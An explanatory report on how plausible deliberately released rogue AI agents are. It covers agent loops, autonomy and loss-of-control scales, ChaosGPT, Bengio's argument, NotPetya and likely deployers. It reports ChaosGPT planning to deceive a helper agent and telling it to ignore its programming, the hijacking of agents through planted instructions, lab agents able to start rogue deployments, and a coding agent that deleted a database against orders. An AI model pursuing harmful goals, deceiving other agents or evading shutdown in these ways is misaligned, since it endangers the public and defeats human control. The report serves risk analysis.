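# Rogue AI agents released on purpose: how plausible is the threat in the near term?

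## What is a deliberately deployed rogue AI agent?

A deliberately deployed rogue AI agent is an AI system that a person or group releases on purpose, with a broad harmful goal and little or no supervision afterwards. The usual example is an agent whose deployer tells it to take control of a power grid and then leaves it alone. Other AI security dangers include criminals who use chatbots to write fraudulent email, outsiders who trick a company's AI assistant into leaking data, and AI systems that do harm nobody asked for.

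The field has no agreed definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the descriptions that leading companies give. OpenAI emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both share the idea that an AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and taking a series of actions toward a goal.

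### From language model to agent

A large language model on its own only continues text. It takes in a prompt, produces a response and keeps no memory of the exchange. Simon Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that the software around the model, called the harness, adds tools and memory. Tools are functions that the model can request by name, such as a web search or a command on a computer. To provide memory, the harness stores the history of the work and sends it to the model again at every step.

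Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness joins the user's instruction to a description of the available tools and sends the text to the model.
2. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for an action, for example to list the files in a folder.
3. If the reply is a request, the harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text.
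4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which can now take the result into account and propose another action.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another action. One instruction can lead to hundreds of actions first. The text grows with each action, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. This lets long jobs continue, though some detail may be lost.

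Willison says a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code on top of an existing model, but a good one takes much more work. The loop works the same way whether or not the goal is harmless. Some people build harnesses, called attack frameworks, specifically to run computer intrusions, either for authorized security testing or for crime.

### Open-ended goals

Suppose a user tells an agent to "summarize this utility's public reports". The instruction specifies the source material and the output, and it is fairly clear when the task is done. The agent makes small decisions, such as what to read first and what to leave out.

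An open-ended goal is an instruction that specifies an outcome but leaves the targets, the means and the stopping point to the agent. One example is "Take control of the grid." The agent has to decide which grid, or which part of one, to target, and whether control means being able to cut the power once or holding on to the system for a month. It must choose between working through computers and working through people, work out what money and machines it needs first, and decide what to do after a failure. It also has to decide when it has finished, which is hard because an agent that gained control could lose it again and might go on defending its position indefinitely.

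An agent can handle a broad goal by splitting it up. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes three levels of planning: strategic for broad aims, tactical for intermediate subgoals and operational for specific actions. Someone who asks an agent to summarize reports has already done the strategic planning. An agent given an open-ended goal has to plan at all three levels, and a bad strategic choice, such as a hopeless target, wastes the work done at the other two.

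The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio pointed out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that almost anyone could give a nefarious goal in ordinary language to a system that understands it, even if imperfectly. Because the system may misunderstand the goal, the deployer cannot be sure of causing the intended harm. Bengio also noted that an agent forms its own subgoals while pursuing the goal it was given, and that gaining control over its surroundings is a subgoal that helps with many others. An agent with instructions about a grid might seek more computing power without being told to. Bengio was writing about future systems smarter than people, but weaker agents also form subgoals, though they are worse at achieving them.

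A deliberately deployed rogue AI agent is one that someone gives a harmful goal and leaves to work on its own. People already commonly use agents this way for harmless purposes. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a legal study of civilians who take part in cyber operations, cites Moltbook, a social platform only for agents, which registered more than 770,000 of them within weeks of its launch. Their owners set the goals, and the agents decided how to pursue them.

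### Three scales for comparing cases

Few real incidents meet the whole definition, so it helps to rate each one on three scales: how broad the agent's goal is, how much of the work the agent does unaided, and whether the deployer can still direct or stop it.

A goal's breadth depends on how many decisions the instruction leaves to the agent. With the narrowest goals, a person specifies both the target and the method. With broader ones, the person names a target, such as one company, and the agent chooses the method. With the broadest, the agent chooses both. Broader goals aren't necessarily harder. Breaking a single well-made cipher, for example, is a narrow goal but a very difficult one.

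For unaided work, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer five levels, which they name after the role left to the user:

- operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request
- collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together
- consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences
- approver: the agent turns to the user only for permission in specified risky situations
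- observer: the agent acts alone and the user can only monitor it

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something the designer chooses, separately from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that has only a calculator has high autonomy if it can run all day without supervision. Deployers can easily give an agent this freedom, so freedom alone is a poor measure of the threat. ChaosGPT, an agent that a user told in 2023 to destroy humanity, had plenty of freedom but made no progress towards that goal. This scale therefore measures how much of the work an agent completes without help, whatever its deployer permits.

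The third scale takes its wording from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. A deployer can leave all the work to an agent and still have an off switch, but may also give up the switch deliberately or find that it no longer works.

Whether other people can also stop the agent depends partly on which model it runs on. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can close the account used to access it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. The developer cannot take back a copy that someone runs on their own machine. That person needs no account and can retrain the model to make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

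### Four cases

The scales separate four situations that are easy to run together.

| Case | Who intends the harm | Breadth of the goal | Work the agent does unaided | Can the deployer direct or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal using AI as a tool | The user | Narrow, often one task at a time | Some; the person joins the steps together | Yes |
| Deliberately deployed rogue agent | The deployer | Broad | All or nearly all | Perhaps at first; the deployer may give up or lose the means |
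| Hijacked agent | An outsider | Usually narrow | As much as the honest user's settings allow | Usually, once the user notices |
| Agent that misbehaves unprompted | Nobody | Any, including an ordinary office task | Varies | Usually, but with no guarantee |

The boundary between a tool and a released agent is gradual. A criminal who picks one company, tells an agent to break into it and checks on progress every few hours has handed over most of the work. But the goal is fairly narrow and the criminal can stop the agent, so the case falls between the top two rows. It moves toward the second row as the criminal lets the agent choose more of the targets and checks on it less.

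Hijacking exploits the agent loop, in which the harness adds the result of each action to the same text that holds the user's instruction. A web page or email that the agent opens may therefore contain sentences that the model takes for orders. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources in *Agents of Chaos* and counted 284 distinct attacks on agents, by this route and others. They found that planted material can stay in an agent's memory and take effect only later, when the agent recalls it. An outsider who hijacks an agent can use whatever access the victim has given it, and doesn't need an agent of their own.

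All three of these cases are misuse, because a person intends the harm and uses AI to cause it. Harmful behavior that neither the developer nor the user asked for is spontaneous misalignment. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, scores such episodes by how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and what it did to hide this. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an agent running a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal* that lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Calling that agent rogue would not be very useful, because it was only incompetent.

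### What people mean by "rogue"

Writers apply the word "rogue" to every case in the table except the criminal with a tool. In 2024, the security company Trend Micro divided "rogue AI" into malicious systems that attackers install, subverted systems that attackers take over, and accidental ones. These categories cover all three remaining rows, and the accidental one is broad enough to include a chatbot that makes things up. Bengio's definition covers any autonomous system that could behave in catastrophically harmful ways, whether or not someone built it for that purpose.

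Others use the word more narrowly, but they disagree about which cases it covers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run "without human knowledge or permission", which excludes anything a person releases on purpose. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect uncontrolled AI from public sources, also leaves out systems that human attackers direct. By contrast, *Rogue agents*, from the security company Snyk, defines them as "malicious or compromised". *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, opens with an assistant that researchers hijacked through a calendar invitation. Yet Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, list hijacked agents and rogue agents as separate risks. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military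 AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, apply the word to both people and AI in one sentence, which calls for keeping military agents away from "rogue actors" and preparing defenses against a "rogue" agent.

This leads to misunderstandings. METR concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026. A reader who has Trend Micro's malicious category in mind could mistake this for a finding about criminals' agents, which METR did not assess. The remedies also differ, because better filtering of what an agent reads helps an honest user whose agent is under attack but doesn't stop a deployer who wants the harm.

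### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control means that nobody can reliably correct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organization Apollo Research, found that official definitions differ widely in how serious an incident must be to qualify. In one of their examples, a coding agent wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The EU code's wording could cover this incident. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international panel, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and here regaining control was simple.

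Stix and colleagues therefore grade loss of control along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both keeping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already started. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
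- Strict loss of control: maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction.

To set the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so that $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100. Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion (a score of 62), which is the US government's highest economic threshold for a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, so none counted as a deviation.

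Persistence is the weak point of the graph by Stix and colleagues. They had no separate figures for it and used the same cost estimate on both axes, so the graph cannot distinguish a disastrous blackout that ends in a day from an agent that does little damage but nobody manages to remove. That difference matters for a released agent, so the definitions of the two axes are more useful here than the plotted points.

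Stix and colleagues also had misalignment and malfunction in mind as triggers, and deliberate release fits their scheme only in part. As long as the deployer can call the agent off, somebody is in control and the harm is misuse, however severe. If the deployer destroys the off switch, or the agent stops responding to it, and nobody else can shut the agent down, the release has become a loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such scenarios would require an AI system to carry out complex plans over long periods by itself and to keep running while people try to shut it down, for instance by copying itself to new hardware. An uncontrolled agent that caused a $500 million blackout before engineers removed it the next day would count as a deviation. One that did tens of billions of dollars of damage and took months to remove would be a bounded loss of control.

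## Where did the idea come from?

Early writing on AI safety was mostly about accidents, in which well-meaning engineers give a powerful system badly chosen goals. In 2016, deliberate release was still a thought experiment about machines far smarter than people. By 2023, an anonymous programmer had tried it with free software.

### Malice by design

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Pistono and Yampolskiy wrote that they knew of no earlier publication on how to design a malevolent machine. They divided the ways an AI system could become malevolent into unintentional ones, such as a programming mistake, and intentional ones, which they thought could be much more serious. They reasoned that because people already write computer viruses on purpose, some will build hazardous AI on purpose. Their list of possible makers includes militaries and doomsday cults.

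The paper leaves out design details that could help such people, but it says that doing the opposite of published safety advice would often produce a dangerous system. It also lists putting AI in charge of energy plants and other critical infrastructure as one way to risk disaster.

Pistono and Yampolskiy relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If that is right, a malicious person can take a finished system instead of building one and, in the paper's words, "just add your own goals". This is close to the present idea of a deliberately deployed rogue agent, but Pistono and Yampolskiy had in mind a superintelligence that could stage coups and secretly run networks of companies. They reported no experiments and didn't say when this might happen.

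They also saw risks in both secret and open code. A malicious builder can escape oversight by keeping code secret, but if the code is open, people with little technical skill can turn a safe product into a harmful one. They said it was unclear how to prevent this.

Yampolskiy was also among the 26 people who wrote a more down-to-earth report two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). It covered only deliberate harm, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. A fraudulent email written for one particular victim works better than a generic one, but it takes skilled labor, so attackers have to choose between quality and quantity. The report's central argument is that AI weakens this trade-off, so more people can carry out attacks, they can do it more often, and targets that were once not worth the trouble become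 worthwhile.

Brundage and colleagues also gave reasons why an attacker might want software that works unsupervised. Some computers aren't connected to outside networks, so malware on them can't receive further orders. Stuxnet, the program that disrupted Iran's nuclear program, had to work without them. Autonomy also puts distance between attackers and victims, which may make people more willing to attack and harder to catch. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb sweeps the corridors of a ministry until it recognizes the finance minister. Investigators trace the robot to a shop where somebody paid cash, but can't trace it any further. Nobody supervises the robot, but its goal is narrow because the attacker has already chosen the victim and the method.

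In 2018 this was a forecast. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, although 62% of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. Their report looked five years ahead, to February 2023. Two months after that, somebody publicly gave an AI agent an extremely broad harmful goal.

### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT, a free, open-source harness, appeared in spring 2023. According to IFLScience, its makers said it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". It used a language model to break the goal into smaller tasks, let the model search the web, and saved information in files as memory. It could also start other AI agents as helpers, and it displayed the model's stated reasoning at each step.

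An anonymous programmer modified Auto-GPT and called the result ChaosGPT. On April 5, 2023, a YouTube channel of the same name posted a video, about 25 minutes long, of the agent running. Its five goals, according to The Quint, were to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The programmer also switched on "continuous mode", which lets the agent keep going without asking for approval. The screen displayed a warning that this mode might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

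Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT then searched Google for "most destructive weapons" and learned from a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb that was the most powerful ever detonated. It decided to post about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers interested in such weapons.

ChaosGPT also started a helper agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, to do more research on weapons. The helper replied that it was only interested in peace. ChaosGPT made a plan to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming, but this didn't work, so ChaosGPT went back to searching by itself. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the outside world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence".

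The publicity had more effect than anything the agent did. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, recorded more than 119,000 views of the video within a week and over 400 likes on the more popular of the two tweets. On April 9 the account began trying to recruit internet personalities, again with no known result.

ChaosGPT failed for fairly simple reasons. It could find public information about a nuclear bomb, but it got no closer to having one. It did whatever seemed relevant next and had no workable way to get from a web search to any of its five goals. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChaosGPT*, a user pointed out that the agent had no special ability to break into password-protected systems and would stop when somebody turned off the laptop. It was therefore far from attaining immortality, one of its goals. The agent also depended on OpenAI's servers, so the company could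 have cut it off.

The evidence about ChaosGPT comes from the programmer's own video and Twitter account, and the same forum user asked how anyone could know that it was still running. Sources also disagree about which model it used. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* names GPT-3.5, while other accounts name the stronger GPT-4.

Press coverage often made the episode sound more dangerous than it was. IFLScience said that an AI program was trying to destroy humanity "right now, as you read this", and mistook Auto-GPT for a language model. Dataconomy (2023) wrote that ChaosGPT had "demonstrated its malicious intentions and capabilities", and repeated its supposed boast of having infiltrated government agencies. The accounts of the video describe no break-in, and a language model can write such a boast without having done what it claims. Even Vice,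 which found the episode funny, concluded that the AI believed nuclear war to be the easiest route to extinction, although a single web search is weak evidence for that. In a follow-up, *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’*, Vice judged that "we do not currently have much to fear".

ChaosGPT was a real but feeble attempt at what Pistono and Yampolskiy had imagined. Somebody gave an existing system a harmful goal, which required no special expertise in AI.

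### Bengio's argument

The following month, Bengio published a more careful case for worrying about deliberate release. It mentions Auto-GPT as proof that people could turn language models, which had little or no agency of their own, into systems that pursue goals. The argument goes in steps:

1. Human brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than any human.
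3. Somebody could therefore build a superintelligent system that acts on its own to achieve goals, and users could probably state those goals in ordinary language.
4. Such a system could cause catastrophic harm unless its goals guaranteed human well-being.
5. Once people know how to build superintelligence, somebody could build a dangerous one.
6. If the recipe is public and the code and hardware are within reach of many people, one or a few people with murderous aims are enough.

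The last step depends on Bengio's view that violent people do limited damage today because they are fairly rare and usually lack the means to kill on a vast scale. A public recipe would give them those means. Nuclear weapons are different, because building one takes huge amounts of money and expertise, and a single bomb destroys a city or region at most.

Even if very few people would use the recipe to do harm, their rarity alone would offer little protection once many people had it. If *n* people have access and each independently has a probability *p* of using it to do harm, the chance that at least one of them tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 63% with a million people and over 99.9% with ten million. An attempt can still fall far short of success, as ChaosGPT's did.

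Bengio raised the obvious objection that people might never build a dangerous system even if they could. He accepted this, but answered that they might still build one in several ways, either deliberately or without realizing the consequences. Another objection was that researchers might learn to make AI systems reliably safe. He replied that nobody had yet done so, and that even a working method would only help if everybody used it. ChatGPT's users had found ways around its restrictions within months, and anyone working with an open-source model could write their own instructions for it.

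These answers show that a deliberate release is possible, but not how likely it is or when it might happen. The six steps also leave out the defenders, who might have equally capable AI. Brundage and colleagues examined the contest between attackers and defenders in 2018 but did not settle who would win in the long run. Bengio also noted that the scenario requires an AI system powerful and intelligent enough to carry out genocidal instructions, which in 2023 was "fortunately not yet the case". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) still count deliberate harm among the risks of unchecked AI agents, which they describe as ranging from misuse to a possibly irreversible loss of human control.

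### Misuse, misalignment or both

Other researchers in 2023 were trying to sort AI risks into categories, and a deliberately released agent didn't fit neatly into one. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) used four categories: malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organizations, and "rogue AIs" that people fail to control. They put deliberate release under malicious use, in a section called "Unleashing AI Agents", but they also wrote there that malicious people could "intentionally create rogue AIs".

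Hendrycks and colleagues called ChaosGPT "merely a warning" because it couldn't make successful long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. The threat therefore depends partly on abilities that can be tested. They also argued that the person who releases an agent doesn't have to tell it to do harm. Some might set a powerful AI free because they think it deserves rights, or because they see AI as humanity's rightful successor. The definition of a deliberately deployed rogue agent excludes such cases because the goal isn't harmful, but the agent could be just as hard to stop.

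Like Bengio, they were concerned about what a small number of people could do. When many people have access to a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them can decide the outcome for everyone. This applies to well-meaning people too. If most research groups think a model is too dangerous to publish but one disagrees, that group can publish it, and nobody can take it back.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) instead sorted risks by accountability, asking whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together, and whether they mean to do it. The first of their six types is harm for which nobody in particular is responsible. The next three are effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, and side effects that a company knowingly ignores. The last two are weaponization by criminals and by states, and a deliberately released agent belongs in one of these.

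Critch and Russell give detailed stories for the other types, except state weaponization, but they thought criminal weaponization was too easy to imagine to need one. They mention only a delivery drone program that someone adapts to carry explosives and a therapy program that someone alters to cause psychological trauma. Both are tools turned to a fairly specific bad use. The taxonomy sorts cases by who is to blame for a released agent, but it doesn't distinguish an agent with an open-ended goal from a drone with a fixed target, and that difference matters a great deal to a defender.

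The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, another author of the 2018 report, argued in *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse* (2023) that misuse makes misalignment more likely. Someone preparing an attack has reason to train a model to be aggressive and to seek power, and is probably less careful than a company with a reputation to protect. The resulting agent may cause harm that its deployer didn't want.

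Steinhardt followed this with *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), which describes four fictional catastrophes. All four assume a hypothetical model of 2030 with superhuman hacking skills and human-level planning. One begins with misalignment, one with economic competition between companies and one with terrorists. In the other, a government launches an AI cyberattack on a limited target and the attack spreads far beyond it. Steinhardt considered this one of the two most plausible scenarios. For each scenario, Steinhardt put the chance that something like it was possible at between 3% and 20%. Steinhardt became moderately less worried after looking into the details, because hacking and biological weapons turned out to be harder than expected.

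### Which premises were still conditional

By the end of 2023, some premises of these arguments were true, but others depended on abilities that AI systems didn't yet have.

| Premise | Who relied on it | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A user can state a harmful goal in ordinary language | Bengio | True |
| Free software can turn a model into an agent | Bengio | True, with Auto-GPT |
| Somebody will give an agent such a goal | Pistono and Yampolskiy; Bengio; Hendrycks and colleagues | True at least once, perhaps as a stunt |
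| The agent can carry out long plans and break into computers | Hendrycks and colleagues; Steinhardt | Conditional |
| The agent can survive and spread | Hendrycks and colleagues; Steinhardt | Conditional |
| The agent is smarter than people in general | Pistono and Yampolskiy; Bengio | Conditional |

The last premise matters most for claims about human extinction. An agent wouldn't have to be smarter than people in general to black out a city, so the relevant abilities for a threat on that scale are planning, hacking and survival.

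## Who would release such an agent, and why?

However capable AI agents become, a deliberate release needs somebody who wants one. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, objected that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but had almost ignored the people who might use them. Torres's term "agential risk" covers the danger that comes from the users, whether they cause a catastrophe on purpose or by mistake. ("Agent" here means anything that can choose its own actions, so it usually refers to a person.)

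Torres imagines a world in which everybody has a button that would wipe out humanity. Anyone who deliberately presses it must be willing to die and want everyone else dead. This rules out nearly all states and political movements, including North Korea and al-Qaeda, which want to change the world and go on living in it.

Releasing an AI agent is less drastic than pressing the button. The deployer can expect to survive, and the goal may be limited to disrupting one country's electricity, so more people might consider it. But unlike someone who presses the button, a deployer who gives an agent a broad goal and stops watching it does not know what will happen. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the deployer wants.

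### Criminals

A criminal who wants money could tell an agent to extort it from whichever companies are easiest to break into. The agent could work on many victims at once, and the criminal would have no accomplices to pay.

Extortion requires restraint. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the decryption keys. Victims have little reason to pay unless they expect to recover their files, so somebody has to keep the keys, negotiate and collect the money. An agent that wiped the files by mistake would destroy the only thing the criminal had to sell. If it shut down a hospital, it could attract more police attention than the ransom was worth.

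Criminals have good reason to give an agent the labor but keep the decisions about whom to attack and when to stop. They may supervise agents less as they become more reliable, just as legitimate businesses do. Even then, a criminal who wants to be paid needs some connection to the agent that investigators can try to trace.

### States and the NotPetya precedent

States have more money and skill than most criminals, and they can protect their hackers from arrest. At least one state has already released destructive software that spread without further instructions.

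On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made the data on infected computers unreadable. The attackers hid it in updates to tax software that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021, *NotPetya*). It displayed a ransom demand, but this was a disguise. The program kept no record of the decryption codes, so paying could not bring the files back (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*).

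The Danish shipping company Maersk had the tax software on a computer in Odessa. NotPetya spread from there through the company's global network and paralyzed 17 of its 76 ports. Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It managed this partly by luck, because a power cut during the attack had disconnected an office in Ghana that held the only surviving copy of some essential network data. Maersk put its own costs at $250 million to $300 million.

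Steinberg and colleagues cite a White House estimate of $10 billion for the total damage from NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues instead compared the profits of companies that bought from the victims with those of similar companies that did not. They identified eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly, which reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion. They estimate that the customers of those eight lost a further $7.3 billion, a figure they call conservative. The White House estimate may include some of the same losses, so these figures shouldn't be added to it.

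It is less clear how much of the spread was accidental. Crosignani and colleagues call it inadvertent, while Steinberg and colleagues think that Russia also meant to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine. According to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), the security company ESET placed 80% of the damage inside Ukraine. But NotPetya also hit Rosneft and Gazprom, two Russian state-owned energy companies, which Russia is very unlikely to have intended.

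Russia denied responsibility for NotPetya, citing infected Russian computers as evidence (Fortune, 2018). Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia anyway in February 2018, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* announced criminal charges in October 2020. These consequences were fairly mild for $10 billion of damage. NotPetya is therefore evidence that a state may accept a great deal of harm to bystanders, and some to its own side, when it expects little punishment.

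NotPetya had a fixed way of spreading and a fixed effect. Unlike an AI agent, it couldn't form a plan or try something new when it failed. An agent with an open-ended goal would be harder to predict, and military hackers usually try to avoid unpredictability. Maschmeyer (2021) argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control in a cyber operation tends to lose some of the other two. The evidence comes from the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including the five operations that the Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion* counts as Russia's major disruptive operations there.

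Secrecy is another reason to keep control. Maschmeyer explained on Lawfare, a national security website, that an operation must stay hidden until it takes effect, because a victim who discovers it can cancel the stolen passwords and remove the malware. An unsupervised agent that attracted attention too early could waste months of preparation. Healey (2022) thinks that Maschmeyer overstates how much these trade-offs limit cyber operations. AI may also weaken the trade-offs, since an agent can do in hours what takes a skilled team weeks. This would speed up an operation but not necessarily give its commanders more control over it.

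### Will states build agents they cannot control?

Dubber and Lazar argued in 2025 that states will build fully autonomous cyber agents anyway, and may lose control of them. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI tools can already help with every stage of a cyberattack. The main missing part is a reliable component that plans the operation and coordinates the rest.
2. States want to be able to threaten each other's electricity, fuel and water, because such threats are a powerful means of coercion.
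3. An autonomous agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates by itself if an enemy kills a country's leaders or cuts the country off from the internet. This would appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons.
4. Rivalry will push states to field these agents as soon as they can, even without full testing.
5. An agent that has spread copies of itself across many networks is extremely hard to remove, so a deployment that goes wrong, or an escape during development, could become a lasting global problem.

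The first step has become easier to accept since Dubber and Lazar wrote. They acknowledged having no public evidence of such an agent in use, and they considered independent decision-making the weakest part of the technology. In 2026, an article on Just Security, a law and policy website, judged that fully autonomous operations could be feasible before the end of the decade and would be extremely valuable to states.

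The second step gives states a reason to build cyber weapons, but not to leave them unsupervised. A state that wants to coerce its neighbors needs an agent that stops when told to. If a country gives in to a threat and the agent blacks out its cities anyway, neither that country nor any other has much reason to give in next time.

The dead hand is a better reason for giving up supervision, because it is meant for a situation in which nobody is left to supervise. However, a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. Dubber and Lazar note, when discussing arms control, that revealing a cyber weapon spoils it, since defenders can then fix the weakness it exploits. A state could announce that it has such an agent and keep the details secret, but its enemies might not believe it. The state would also have to trust the agent not to mistake an ordinary internet outage for an attack.

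There is some newer evidence for the fourth step. Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, quote the US cyber strategy of March 2026, which promises to adopt AI agents rapidly, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". This shows that Washington wants such agents, though the word "securely" suggests that it doesn't intend to give up control. A US memo on hacking by private companies, which Just Security also analyzed in 2026, lets companies act against foreign criminal groups but forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people. Military researchers are also aware of the control problem. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), a research agenda with a corresponding author at the US Military Academy, lists "control deficit" as a keyword.

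The last step relies on software needing no fuel or ammunition, whereas an armed robot that its army can no longer control soon runs out of both. Dubber and Lazar accepted that a large model scattered across many machines would run slowly and unreliably, and they expected engineers to take a few more years to solve this. They also recommended AI tools for defense, which have since had some success. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used agents to detect intruders almost immediately.

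Dubber and Lazar make a good case that states will build highly autonomous cyber agents, but a weaker one that states will build them without an off switch. The more likely danger is that a state expects to keep control of its agent and fails to. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* gives a fictional example, in which state-backed hackers release an adaptive virus against an enemy's financial system. The virus spreads around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money.

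### Terrorists and apocalyptic groups

Most terrorists have goals that a released agent could easily undermine. They "have constituencies and things they want to achieve", as the security researcher Zachary Kallenborn said in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023). A movement fighting for a region's independence gains little if its agent cuts off power to that region's hospitals. It also cannot offer to stop the attacks in return for concessions if it has no way to stop them.

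Apocalyptic groups differ because their goals are broad. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) identify three beliefs that could lead a group to try to destroy humanity or civilization. One is that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Another is that nature can flourish only without people. The third is that ending all human life would be a kindness because it would end all suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had explicitly adopted this third belief.

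The best-known case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to set off an apocalyptic war. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, but the attack came nowhere near starting a world war. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the ambitions of such groups have always far exceeded their abilities.

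For a group like Aum, an agent might supply the missing skills, and the group would worry less than a criminal about leaving it unsupervised. It could still have some reason to worry, because Aum expected its own followers to survive the war. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill off humanity and then repopulate the Earth with a few chosen people, so it needed the planet to stay habitable. Neither group would want an agent that might kill its members or make the Earth uninhabitable.

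Torres found no notable group that wanted to kill everyone, including its own members. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, died by suicide, but they didn't try to kill anyone else. Torres warned that a group that wants to kill both itself and everyone else could still emerge. Extinction isn't the only worrying aim. Torres (2023) lists three others in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilization, and triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war.

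Individuals are harder to rule out than groups. Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among eight billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. They are somewhat reassured that an attack on that scale would currently be much harder for one person than for a group, and that a group's members would generally all have to share the motive. A capable agent would weaken this protection, because a lone attacker could use it in place of accomplices. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the chance of terrorists causing human extinction or the collapse of civilization to be extremely low in the near to medium term, but that judgment doesn't cover a regional blackout, which would be far easier to cause.

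Torres suspects that the largest category of dangerous people is individuals with private grievances. One example is Marvin Heemeyer, who armored a bulldozer in 2004 and demolished buildings in a Colorado town after a long zoning dispute. He killed nobody else before dying by suicide. Someone like this has no profit to protect and may not care about getting caught, so an unsupervised agent has few drawbacks for them. But such people tend to have far fewer resources than a state.

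### People who want AI to replace humanity

Hendrycks and colleagues name Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, among those who see AI as humanity's successor. They also quote the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. These opinions about the long-term future are not evidence that either man would release a harmful agent, and neither is known to have tried.

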